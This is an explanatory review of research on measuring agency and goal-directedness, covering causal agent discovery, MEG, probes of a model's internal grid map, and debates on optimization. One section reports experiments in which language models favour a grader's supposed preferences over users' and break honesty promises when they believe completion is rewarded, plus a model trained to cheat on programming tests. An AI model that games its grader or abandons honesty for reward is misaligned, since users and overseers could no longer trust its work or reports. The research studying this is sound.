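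In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can move left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The variables are the mouse's move D, its position X, and whether it gets the cheese, U. The causal diagram is D → X → U.

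Each variable also has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism of U is how often the cheese is on each side, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. The experimenter changes a mechanism by altering the conditions for every trial and giving the mouse time to learn about the change, but changes an ordinary variable by interfering in a single trial, for example by lifting the mouse onto the left square.

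Under the original conditions, moving right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows what happens when the experimenter changes the ice, the cheese, or both.

| Chance of ending up where intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if moving right | Success if moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
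| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese reverses its policy if either the ice or the cheese changes, but not if both change. To discover such dependencies, the algorithm takes each pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. In this example, it draws arrows to the policy from the mechanisms of both X and U.

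These arrows don't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes being on a particular square, but the experimenter can find out by cutting links. One cut makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it stands. A mouse that cares only about cheese then stops responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Its response to the cheese's location can't be a means to anything else in the diagram, because nothing there depends on U. The experimenter also cuts the link between the mouse's move and its position. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been responding because of what its moves could achieve.

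Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if it remains when the experimenter cuts the effects of the variable at its start, but disappears when the experimenter cuts the effects of the variable at its end. The algorithm labels the first variable a utility and the second a decision. In the example, the only terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of U to the mouse's policy, so getting the cheese is the utility and the move is the decision.

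"Discovering Agents" proves that its causal discovery procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent finds its best policy after every change. Real mice learn slowly and sometimes not at all, so a mouse that fails to adapt may want the cheese but not understand the ice.

### What counts as the system

The lead weight inside the dial fails the test because it stays where it is when someone repaints the dial so that the weight now brings it to X0. A thermostat also fails, because it doesn't change its behaviour when someone rewires the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same of most policies that a machine learns by trial and error, because the finished policy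 no longer adapts but training in a different environment would have produced a different one.

By this reasoning, the lead weight is also part of an agent if we include the person who put it there. The test can therefore distinguish the weight from an adaptive machine only if we decide how much of each one's history to include.

The labels also depend on the choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if we leave out the reading, the thermometer becomes the utility. They consider all three answers reasonable, since a designer chose the blueprint to get a certain thermometer, and the thermometer to get correct readings.

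Coarse-graining can even change how many agents the algorithm finds. In some learning systems, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor takes the action the critic rates highest. The algorithm finds two agents with different utilities if the diagram includes the critic's predictions, and one agent if the diagram omits them. The algorithm also makes mistakes when its assumptions fail. It treats a person and a robot with the same utility as a single agent, and it misses an agent that can affect its own utility only through another agent's reaction to its policy.

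The test gives a yes or no for each variable, so we can't use it to compare how strongly two systems pursue a goal. Like MEG, it is practical mainly in simulations because it requires control over every mechanism in the diagram.

### Changing what a language model believes

A finished language model's weights stay fixed, so it won't learn from new conditions as a mouse would. But an experimenter can train it to believe that conditions have changed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether models do what people want or what they expect to earn a high score. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that pursues the score behaves the same as one that pursues the developers' intentions.

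The researchers, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that users preferred the alternative. The other copy read the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If R is how often a copy uses the style, the measure is

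gap = R(grader prefers the style, users the alternative) − R(users prefer the style, grader the alternative)

A positive gap means the grader's supposed preferences had more influence than the users'. For their main comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that changes would still show up in styles that a model almost always or almost never uses.

The documents had to put the two authorities in conflict because, in early trials that described only one authority's preference, the models assumed that the others agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership favoured it too. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognize that it was being tested.

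The method was tested on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, each trained to please a different authority (the grader, the users or the leadership). On short programming tasks, the gap correctly indicated which authority each version had been trained to please.

They then tested two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete the work.

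| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the two beliefs are equally likely, the model's choice carries 0.02 bits of information about its belief at the early stage and 0.50 bits at the late stage. The model's honesty at the late stage therefore depended heavily on its belief about the grader's preference. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

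Both sets of documents made the early model break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty. This side effect matters less for the comparison between copies, since both copies read about honesty. A larger limitation is that the gap can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal. The terminal arrows that Kenton and colleagues use could in principle separate these cases. One would have to convince the model that approval has no further consequences and see whether it still follows the grader.

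### Separating effort from ability

GD compares a model's results with those its abilities would allow. To calculate it, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately and simulated a model that uses all of them fully.

In the task of building the tallest tower from two blocks, each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In each of 10,000 runs, the simulation adds the model's separately measured errors to the true heights and picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

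With five blocks, two chosen at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres, and the two tallest average 17.5. Suppose the simulated towers average 17.3 centimetres and the model's real ones 16.8. Then

GD = (16.8 − 15) / (17.3 − 15) = 0.78

The model misses 22% of the improvement that its own measuring skill would have allowed, and it is not penalized for failing to reach 17.5 centimetres.

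A second task gives the heights and asks for two towers as close in height as possible. This requires thinking of arrangements, working out their heights and picking the best. A third task adds building the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the model's own and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appears in the reply. The last task combines all of this with unknown heights.

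The eight models, all since superseded, were Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores, close to 1. Both made mistakes in the third task, but they built about as well as they had in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect when they only had to build a given arrangement, yet did no better than the others on the whole task.

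Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. To check whether long conversations were confusing the models, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length explains at most part of the problem.

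A low score may still have other causes. A model may be able to do each step but unable to plan how to combine them, although the transcripts suggest that the models nearly always had the right plan. It may also have a competing goal. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. GD only measures effort towards the goal in the prompt, so such a model could score low while being strongly goal-directed towards something else.

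### Maps and plans inside a model

A system can also fail because its model of its surroundings is wrong. For example, it may choose moves that are sensible for the maze it has modeled but not for the one it is in. To test for this, an observer needs evidence of what that model contains.

What a model writes is the easiest evidence to collect. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) counts references to the final objective in 946 plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the objective in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Across all models, they gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini mentioned the objective more often when it was closer to winning, so a strong position might explain both the references and the gains. A model can also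 pursue an objective without writing about it.

Arghal and colleagues looked instead at *activations*, the numbers that a network computes while it processes text. They first tested how well GPT-OSS-20B navigated grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, which ranged from having no inner walls to being dense mazes. The model could see the whole grid. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest.

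Arghal and colleagues then mirrored, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as usually going right. They also changed the consequences of an action, as Kenton and colleagues recommend. The model collected the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way, and far less often when the key opened nothing. It still sometimes collected the useless key, and Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

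Researchers trained small networks called *probes* to predict the contents of each grid square from the model's activations, which tested how the model represented the grid. The best probe was right for about 70% of squares. It placed the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but it was poor at locating walls. On 11 by 11 grids, a simpler linear probe was right for 39.1% of squares, compared with 75.7% for the best probe.

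Other probes predicted the model's next moves. The best one identified the next move 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Over the same interval, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. The model seems to start with a rough picture of the whole grid and end with a decision about the next step. Longer plans were harder to predict. Using activations from before the reasoning, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

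Finally, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the mistakes came from inaccurate beliefs, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

This conclusion needs some caution. About 87% of the model's moves fit the real grid, a higher share than fit the decoded map, so the model probably had information about the grid that the probe missed. Even an unrelated map would make roughly a quarter to a half of the mistakes look correct by chance, because one or two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal. In the densest mazes, where there is usually only one right direction, the decoded maps accounted for 37.4% of mistakes.

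Changing the map inside the model and checking whether its moves also change would give better evidence. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing a single layer's activations at the text positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced every layer's activations at once, either in the description of the grid or just before the answer. The probes therefore found information that correlates with the model's choices, but the experiments don't show that the model used it in the form the probes read.

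### Classifiers for goal-directedness

Arghal and colleagues knew which goal they had given the model. An earlier attempt by Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, aimed to detect goal-directedness without knowing the goal. They compared two ways of generating a policy: choosing one completely at random, or choosing a random reward function and finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score of a policy π is

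G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random choice)

This score has the same form as Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. It can rarely be calculated exactly, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from a reward function, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

In decision problems with ten states, the most useful clue for identifying policies that came from a reward function was whether the policy stayed in one state forever. These policies did so less often and visited states with more exits. Xu and Rivera later showed a weakness in classifiers that use such clues. They altered 70 to 80 actions in policies for a simulated taxi so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

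They also applied the idea to the language model Llama 2 7B by comparing sparse and frequent rewards. They trained one version to predict a single random token (a word or part of a word) in each solution to a maths problem, and another to predict every token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two versions from their activations. It also ranked versions trained on a different set of maths problems in the expected order, with one-token training as the sparsest, then ten-token, then full training.

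However, there is no obvious reason learning from one token per text should make a model more goal-directed. The result shows that the amount of feedback detectably affects the activations. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they had no independent way to determine which systems were goal-directed.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such classifier can work, because different systems may pursue the same goal through very different internal states. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds were in different places. They then gave the networks' raw weights to linear and non-linear classifiers, which had to identify which task each network had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, both kinds of classifier did no better than chance.

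This result is surprising for such simple networks. If a linear network has no hidden layer, its weights give the direction of the boundary between the clouds, so tasks with different boundaries should produce visibly different weights. With a hidden layer, many sets of weights give the same boundary. For example, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit leaves the output unchanged. A linear classifier can then learn little from the individual weights, because each is as likely to be positive as negative. But multiplying the layers' weight matrices together still gives the boundary, so a classifier's failure to identify the task from raw weights doesn't show that they contain no information about it.

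The experiment shows even less about activations in a large model. When networks are trained separately, the weight in a given position can play a different role in each network. Arghal and colleagues compared activations from a single network as it processed different grids, so each position kept its role. Xu and Rivera's versions of Llama also shared a common origin. The experiment does suggest that a probe trained on one model may fail on an unrelated one.

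Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. Someone who examined its brain would find only the search for yellow. Offering the mouse white cheese and yellow wax would show which it pursues, so probes work best alongside experiments that change the conditions.

Researchers have also begun to change internal states directly. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that the activations of its model Claude Fable 5 distinguish tasks that are easier to cheat on from those that are harder to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers steered the activations away from the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone can provide, because it shows that the representation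 affects the model's behaviour. It doesn't establish that the model's goal is a high score, since a model might also use information about the grader to work out what its developers want.

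## Whether a high score identifies an agent

AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argued in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) that a high score isn't enough to show that a system is an agent. A test based on the score alone would be convenient, because scoring an outcome takes far less work than retraining a model or steering its activations. The definitions Filan criticized count a system as optimizing for something if there is much more of that thing than there would be if the system didn't exist or acted randomly. He worried that people might train a neural network to choose actions without realizing that it had begun to optimize for something itself, and he wanted a definition of optimization that people could check against source code.

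### Caps, livers and a hidden Go master

A bottle cap meets this condition. If an open bottle has a 1/8 chance of still holding its water after a month, and a capped one always does, the cap scores 3 bits. Filan objected that the cap is only a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay in. He granted that Yudkowsky can exclude the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a shorter description than any goal, as with the coin that always lands heads. But he was uneasy about relying on this, because anyone who has a program's source code can work out what it will do without referring to goals, and some programs with known source code seem to optimize.

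The liver is a harder case because it has no short description. Without it, a person would die and stop earning, and given how the rest of the body works, almost nothing else the liver could do would make its owner much richer. The liver therefore scores highly when outcomes are ranked by its owner's bank balance. Filan thought it wrong to conclude that livers optimize for money. The connection comes from evolution, which favoured people who reproduce. Reproducing has a lot to do with having money, and a working liver helps with both.

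One reader suggested that the liver affects the bank balance through health, so health is the better candidate for its goal. The theorem on pseudo-terminal goals in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* only partly supports this. Suppose blood sugar is equally likely to be low or high, the liver can release sugar or store it, and the right response keeps its owner well enough to earn. A liver that always responds correctly gets an MEG score of 1 bit for blood sugar. It also gets 1 bit for money, because earning as much as possible requires the same responses. The theorem guarantees only that the score for blood sugar is at least as high as the score for money.

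A low score doesn't rule out an agent either. Filan's later post *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a good Go player who thinks carefully about every move, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If the player vanished or began to play badly, Shin would take over and do better. If Shin would win 999 games in 1,000, a win by the player scores only 0.001 bits relative to a world without him, even though he is trying to win.

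A reader replied that someone who cared only about their side winning *should* let Shin play, so a low score is fair. But the player can't hand over to someone he doesn't know is there. The same reader admitted that mistaken beliefs are a problem and gave a more extreme example. Alice has spent her life in a room with a button, and people have given her every possible proof that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when it actually destroys them. An observer who looked only at results would conclude that Alice wants to destroy paintings. To avoid this, the observer has to judge her choices by her beliefs. That means either assuming the same prior for every agent, which makes agents with other priors look foolish, or somehow finding out Alice's own.

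### A tendency to return to a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint proposed looking at how a system responds to disturbance instead of how improbable its results are. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so despite disturbances on the way. The system includes everything involved, so a robot and the vase it is moving form one system.

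One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds √2 by gradient descent. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly moves it slightly in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program can still end at √2, whereas changing a variable in the middle of a calculation ruins most programs' output. The range of values that lead back to √2 is narrower than Flint claims. With the step size in his code, any new value between 0 and about 15.8 leads back to √2, but −1 leads to −√2, and from 100 the guesses grow without limit.

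A ball in a valley is an optimizing system, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Billiard balls in motion aren't, because moving one changes where they come to rest. A satellite isn't either, since it stays in its new orbit after a push. A wall across the valley's slope would stop the ball, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Adding the robot makes the system more robust to obstacles. It also adds a weakness, because changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it or make it push the ball uphill.

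The bottle cap doesn't meet this definition because water that has left the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that optimizes. In his view, a person who works to make money and the economy together form an optimizing system, and asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

Flint didn't intend the definition to pick out agents. It includes trees, which can regrow after someone cuts through the trunk, although no part of a tree directs the rest. He thought *retargetability* might come closer to agency. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot move the vase to a different table, but no microscopic change makes a ball roll to a different part of the valley.

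Wentworth objected that the definition requires a process that unfolds over time. A program could find the minimum of a function by solving an equation algebraically, without holding a guess that someone could disturb. Flint answered that such programs are very rare, because most numerical methods repeatedly improve a guess. Wentworth replied that the repeated steps often solve a smaller problem inside the original one, such as computing the square root in the quadratic formula.

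Another reader tried to count one-step programs as optimizers by looking at the memory that will hold the answer. This memory can start with any contents but always ends with the correct answer. Wentworth asked whether this made every deterministic program with an output an optimizer, and the reader said it pretty much did.

### Seven test cases

The table applies five measures to seven systems. Optimization power is measured relative to the system's absence or to random results. The last two columns show whether each system meets Flint's definition and whether it changes its policy when its actions have new effects.

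| System and result | Optimization power | Empowerment | MEG | Returns to its target | Adapts to new effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball reaches the bottom of a valley | high | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Bottle cap keeps water in | high | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Liver keeps its owner earning | high | above 0 | above 0 | only as part of a person | no |
| Thermostat keeps a room warm | high | above 0 | above 0 | yes, with the room | no |
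| Natural selection produces fit organisms | high | unclear | unclear | yes | yes |
| Gradient descent finds √2 | high | unclear | unclear | yes | yes |
| Program plays perfect checkers | high | above 0 | above 0 | partly | no |

A high optimization power doesn't show that a system is an agent. Flint's program stops less than a billionth away from √2, which scores over 30 bits relative to a random number between 0 and 2. A reader of Yudkowsky's posts asked whether the principle of least action would count as infinitely intelligent. Physicists can calculate a quantity called the action for every path a planet might take, and the real path always had a lower action than any other path the reader could think of.

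Empowerment and MEG exclude the ball and the cap because each can do only one thing. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses a system with a single action to check that calculations of empowerment give zero when they should. It also shows that if a variable follows a schedule set from outside, but the model treats it as the system's choice, the system appears to have 1 bit of empowerment when it has none.

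These exclusions therefore depend on what the observer counts as an action. One of Filan's readers proposed that an optimizer needs some awareness, at least two options, and a link between them that tends to increase something. The reader noticed that bubbles in boiling water would then qualify if they are said to have the option of moving another way. Similarly, the ball gets 1 bit under MEG if it starts equally often on either slope and the observer lists rolling left and rolling right as its options, because it always takes the one that leads down. The entries for natural selection and gradient descent are unclear because it isn't obvious whether a mutation or a gradient step is a choice.

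A thermostat more plausibly has two options, since it can switch the heater on or off. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, exclude it on different grounds. They divide systems into those that only react, those that have memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose rules change through their own activity. Only systems in the third class can be agents, although not all of them are. The paper lists on/off thermostats as purely reactive and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, as having memory. Neither kind can be an agent on this view, but the boundary between the first two classes evidently depends on how one describes the device.

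The adaptation test also excludes the thermostat, but natural selection and gradient descent pass it. If the climate changes, different genes spread, and if someone changes the function while gradient descent is running, its guess moves toward the new minimum. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar result for machine learning, counting the training process as an agent but usually not the policy it produces.

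The perfect checkers program fails if it only looks up stored answers, because it would keep making the same moves even if someone changed the rules so that the first player to lose all their pieces wins. It only partly returns to its target, because the proof of perfect play covers games from the standard starting position, and the program might have no answer if someone moved a piece by hand.

### Ability, resources, luck and easy goals

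A high score is also weak evidence of a system's ability. Armstrong noted that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. Likewise, a naive search program spread across the internet has more than a much better program running on Colossus, a codebreaking computer from the 1940s. He didn't consider this a fault, because the score is meant to measure the power a system has in its real situation.

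Another reader of Yudkowsky's posts imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. Without rank or force, he could then achieve far more than Einstein, because he can think of an action that wouldn't occur to Einstein. If the password is ten random lower-case letters, typing it correctly scores 47 bits relative to random typing, and all of that comes from what somebody told him.

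Luck can make an agent look less able than it is, as well as more able. Kagan and colleagues point out that the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards. Averaging over many games removes most of the luck, but it doesn't remove the king's advantage over the peasant. To compare their ability, we would have to give them the same resources and the same task, much as people taking an IQ test get the same time and no mechanical aids.

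An AI's goal can also keep its score low. An AI that only wants a coin not to land heads can score about 1 bit at most, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds machinery around a star to make sure the coin is gone. An extremely intelligent AI with sensors but no way to affect the outside world scores nothing for changing it. When a reader suggested that a chess computer would still be intelligent if nobody moved the pieces for it, someone asked how we could then distinguish it from an inert metal box. Another reader gave the example of a tree that was supposedly excellent at chess but unable to communicate.

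### Effort and intelligence

The score also doesn't measure effort. Of the two ten-million-bit outputs, the alternating string scores higher than the pleasant song, although it is much easier to produce. Similarly, a reader pointed out that finding the top of a single hill is easier than finding the highest of many peaks, even if the two targets take up equal shares of the map.

Yudkowsky replied that this is a question about effort, which is a different quantity. How hard a result is to find depends on the search process. A human engineer might get from one design to another in one step, while natural selection, which has to work by changing DNA, might need many steps.

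Yudkowsky thought that treating easy problems as needing no optimization leads to absurd conclusions. By that standard, playing checkers would require no optimization, since a program can now play it perfectly, as mechanically as water runs downhill. He held that the program is the most powerful possible optimizer for checkers from the standard starting position, though perhaps not the most efficient, and that its determinism is irrelevant.

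Yudkowsky defined intelligence differently, as *efficient cross-domain optimization*. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, is like the bee because it can't do anything outside its own domain. Natural selection works across many domains but very inefficiently, because it has to test each variation in real organisms. By this definition, neither the checkers program nor natural selection is very intelligent, even though both have high optimization power.

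Breadth also affects how easily someone can defeat an optimizer. An asteroid heading for Earth doesn't correct its course after a push. A tiger follows a person who runs, and if the person climbs a tree, the tiger waits under it. But poisoned meat defeats the tiger because tigers didn't evolve to deal with poison.

Efficiency is harder to define than breadth. One reader compared a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader with a phone that thinks like a second-grader and uses a thousandth of the resources. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. Another reader suspected that the definition was circular. Energy seems a natural measure of resources, but a system's abilities determine which stores of energy it can use, so one may need to know how intelligent the system is before counting its resources.

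### Optimization without agency

Altair thinks optimization and agency are different. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argued that optimization needs only an ordering, because it happens whenever a system's state moves up that ordering. An agent also has to choose between actions with uncertain results, which requires a utility function because an ordering can't settle every comparison between gambles.

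According to Altair, gradient descent never has to make such a choice, because it works out which direction is downhill and goes that way. Natural selection doesn't choose either, because mutations occur at random and some organisms die. On this view, both are optimizers but not agents, which contradicts the adaptation test. When a participant pointed out that gradient descent might count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, Altair answered that this seemed far from the ordinary meaning of "agent".

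Other participants doubted that utilities mark the boundary. A system can act under uncertainty without comparing gambles, for example by picking an action at random. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a system whose choices meet certain conditions behaves as if it had utilities, but concluding that such a system is an agent requires a further argument. Another objection was that everything has some trivial utility function.

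One participant described a ball that rolls into a large hole twice as often as into a medium one, and ten times as often as into a small one. These frequencies could serve as weights on the outcomes, so even a ball might have something like utilities. The participant admitted that it would be circular to derive the weights from the ball's behaviour and then use them to score it. Altair replied that he had worked only with deterministic systems, which follow a single path and have no such frequencies.

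Altair allowed that someone might be able to describe natural selection as calculating expected utility, and a simple case suggests that he was right to. Suppose a steady variety of plant multiplies its numbers by 1.2 every year. A risky variety doubles in good years and halves in bad ones, and the two are equally common. The risky variety's average yearly factor is 1.25, but a good year and a bad year cancel out, so the steady variety takes over in the long run. Selection here favours the variety with the higher average logarithm of its yearly growth factor, which ranks gambles just as a utility function does. Nothing in the process calculates that average or chooses a plant because of it. If natural selection isn't an agent, ranking gambles consistently is not enough for agency.

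According to the Dovetail group's page *Optimization*, the missing ingredient is that agents, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, are "trying" to bring about the changes they make. Altair thinks defining "trying" would take a lot of additional machinery, and he has left the concept out of his work on optimization.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

Filan believes that agency is a fact about a system's mechanism. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet found a definition that would let people identify agency from that mechanism. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that whether something is an agent always depends on the observer's choices.

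The paper requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in pursuit of that goal. To check any of these conditions, an observer must first make a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

Drawing a boundary around a person using a stick requires deciding whether the stick is part of the person. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes. Attributing a goal to a system requires a rule for excluding trivial goals. Without one, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could count as wanting 20°, and a rock could count as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes matter. A working thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if its rule has to change.

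The paper calls a set of these choices a *reference frame* and concludes that agency is relative to one. Its argument is philosophical, with no formal proof or mathematical definition of a frame. The argument gives good reason to think that an observer needs a frame to judge whether a system is an agent, but not that the judgment always changes with the frame. For example, a system might have a meaningful goal only in one frame and be adaptive only in another, in which case it is not an agent in either.

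Rajcic and Søgaard similarly conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They argue that anyone who adopts Dennett's intentional stance gives up on objective measurement, because different goals may predict the same behaviour equally well. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations, through features such as persistence, but an observer measuring persistence still has to decide what the system is persisting in.

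Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of a perspective and can't be an objective feature of a system. This confuses "relative" with "subjective". A train passenger can be moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track and stationary relative to the seat. Both speeds are facts, and different observers can measure them and get the same results.

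Scores for agency can be objective in the same way. The perfect mouse's MEG score depends on how many moves the observer lists, but anyone who uses the same list will calculate the same score. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, but it gives a definite probability once someone specifies the possible goals and devices and the weight of each. Tsiokos similarly argues that choosing what to measure and over what period is part of specifying the system, not an arbitrary effect of the observer.

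Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a general rule for doing this with an agency score. Two researchers who use different variables therefore usually have to repeat the calculation to compare their results. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* also leaves open how to choose a frame, although it suggests that predictive power might be a good criterion. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

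The best way to describe a system may depend on what someone needs to predict. On an ordinary day, "the thermostat wants the room to be at 20°" predicts the temperature well. That description fails if an electrician rewires the heater to cool the room, because the thermostat won't search for another way to reach 20°.
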